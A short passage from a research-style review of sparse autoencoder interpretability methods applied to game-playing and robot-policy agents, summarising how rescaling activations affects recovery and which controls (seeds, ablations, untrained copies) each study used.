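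The retraining step can change other things besides the seed. Xiao and Wilson trained SAEs on artificial action scores in which the last weight matrix stretched some directions up to 100 times more than others. The average match with the true directions was 0.506. Removing the stretching, which loses no information, raised the average match to 0.913 because the concepts in that test were sparse before the stretching. When the concepts were sparse only after the stretching, removing it made recovery worse.

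| Step | Agents that received it |
|---|---|
| All strengths | Sokoban, chess and OpenVLA, through precision on activations above a threshold |
| Clusters | Ms. Pac-Man, feature 63, sorted by eye |
| Ablation within clusters | Ms. Pac-Man, feature 63; robot policies, by task |
| Avoided states | None |
| Single units and probes | Sokoban (both); chess and OpenVLA (units) |
| New SAE seeds | OpenVLA and π0.5 |
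| Untrained copy | OpenVLA |

The chess study came closest to testing states the policy avoids, because its positions came from human games, but it didn't compare them with positions from the network's own play. DuPlessie's 24 Ms. Pac-Man agents could supply the missing states with little extra work, because games from all 24 are already recorded and the weaker agents probably reach many situations that the stronger ones avoid. The reported tests with new SAE seeds and untrained copies used robot policies that learned from demonstrations, so neither control has been reported for agents trained on reward.
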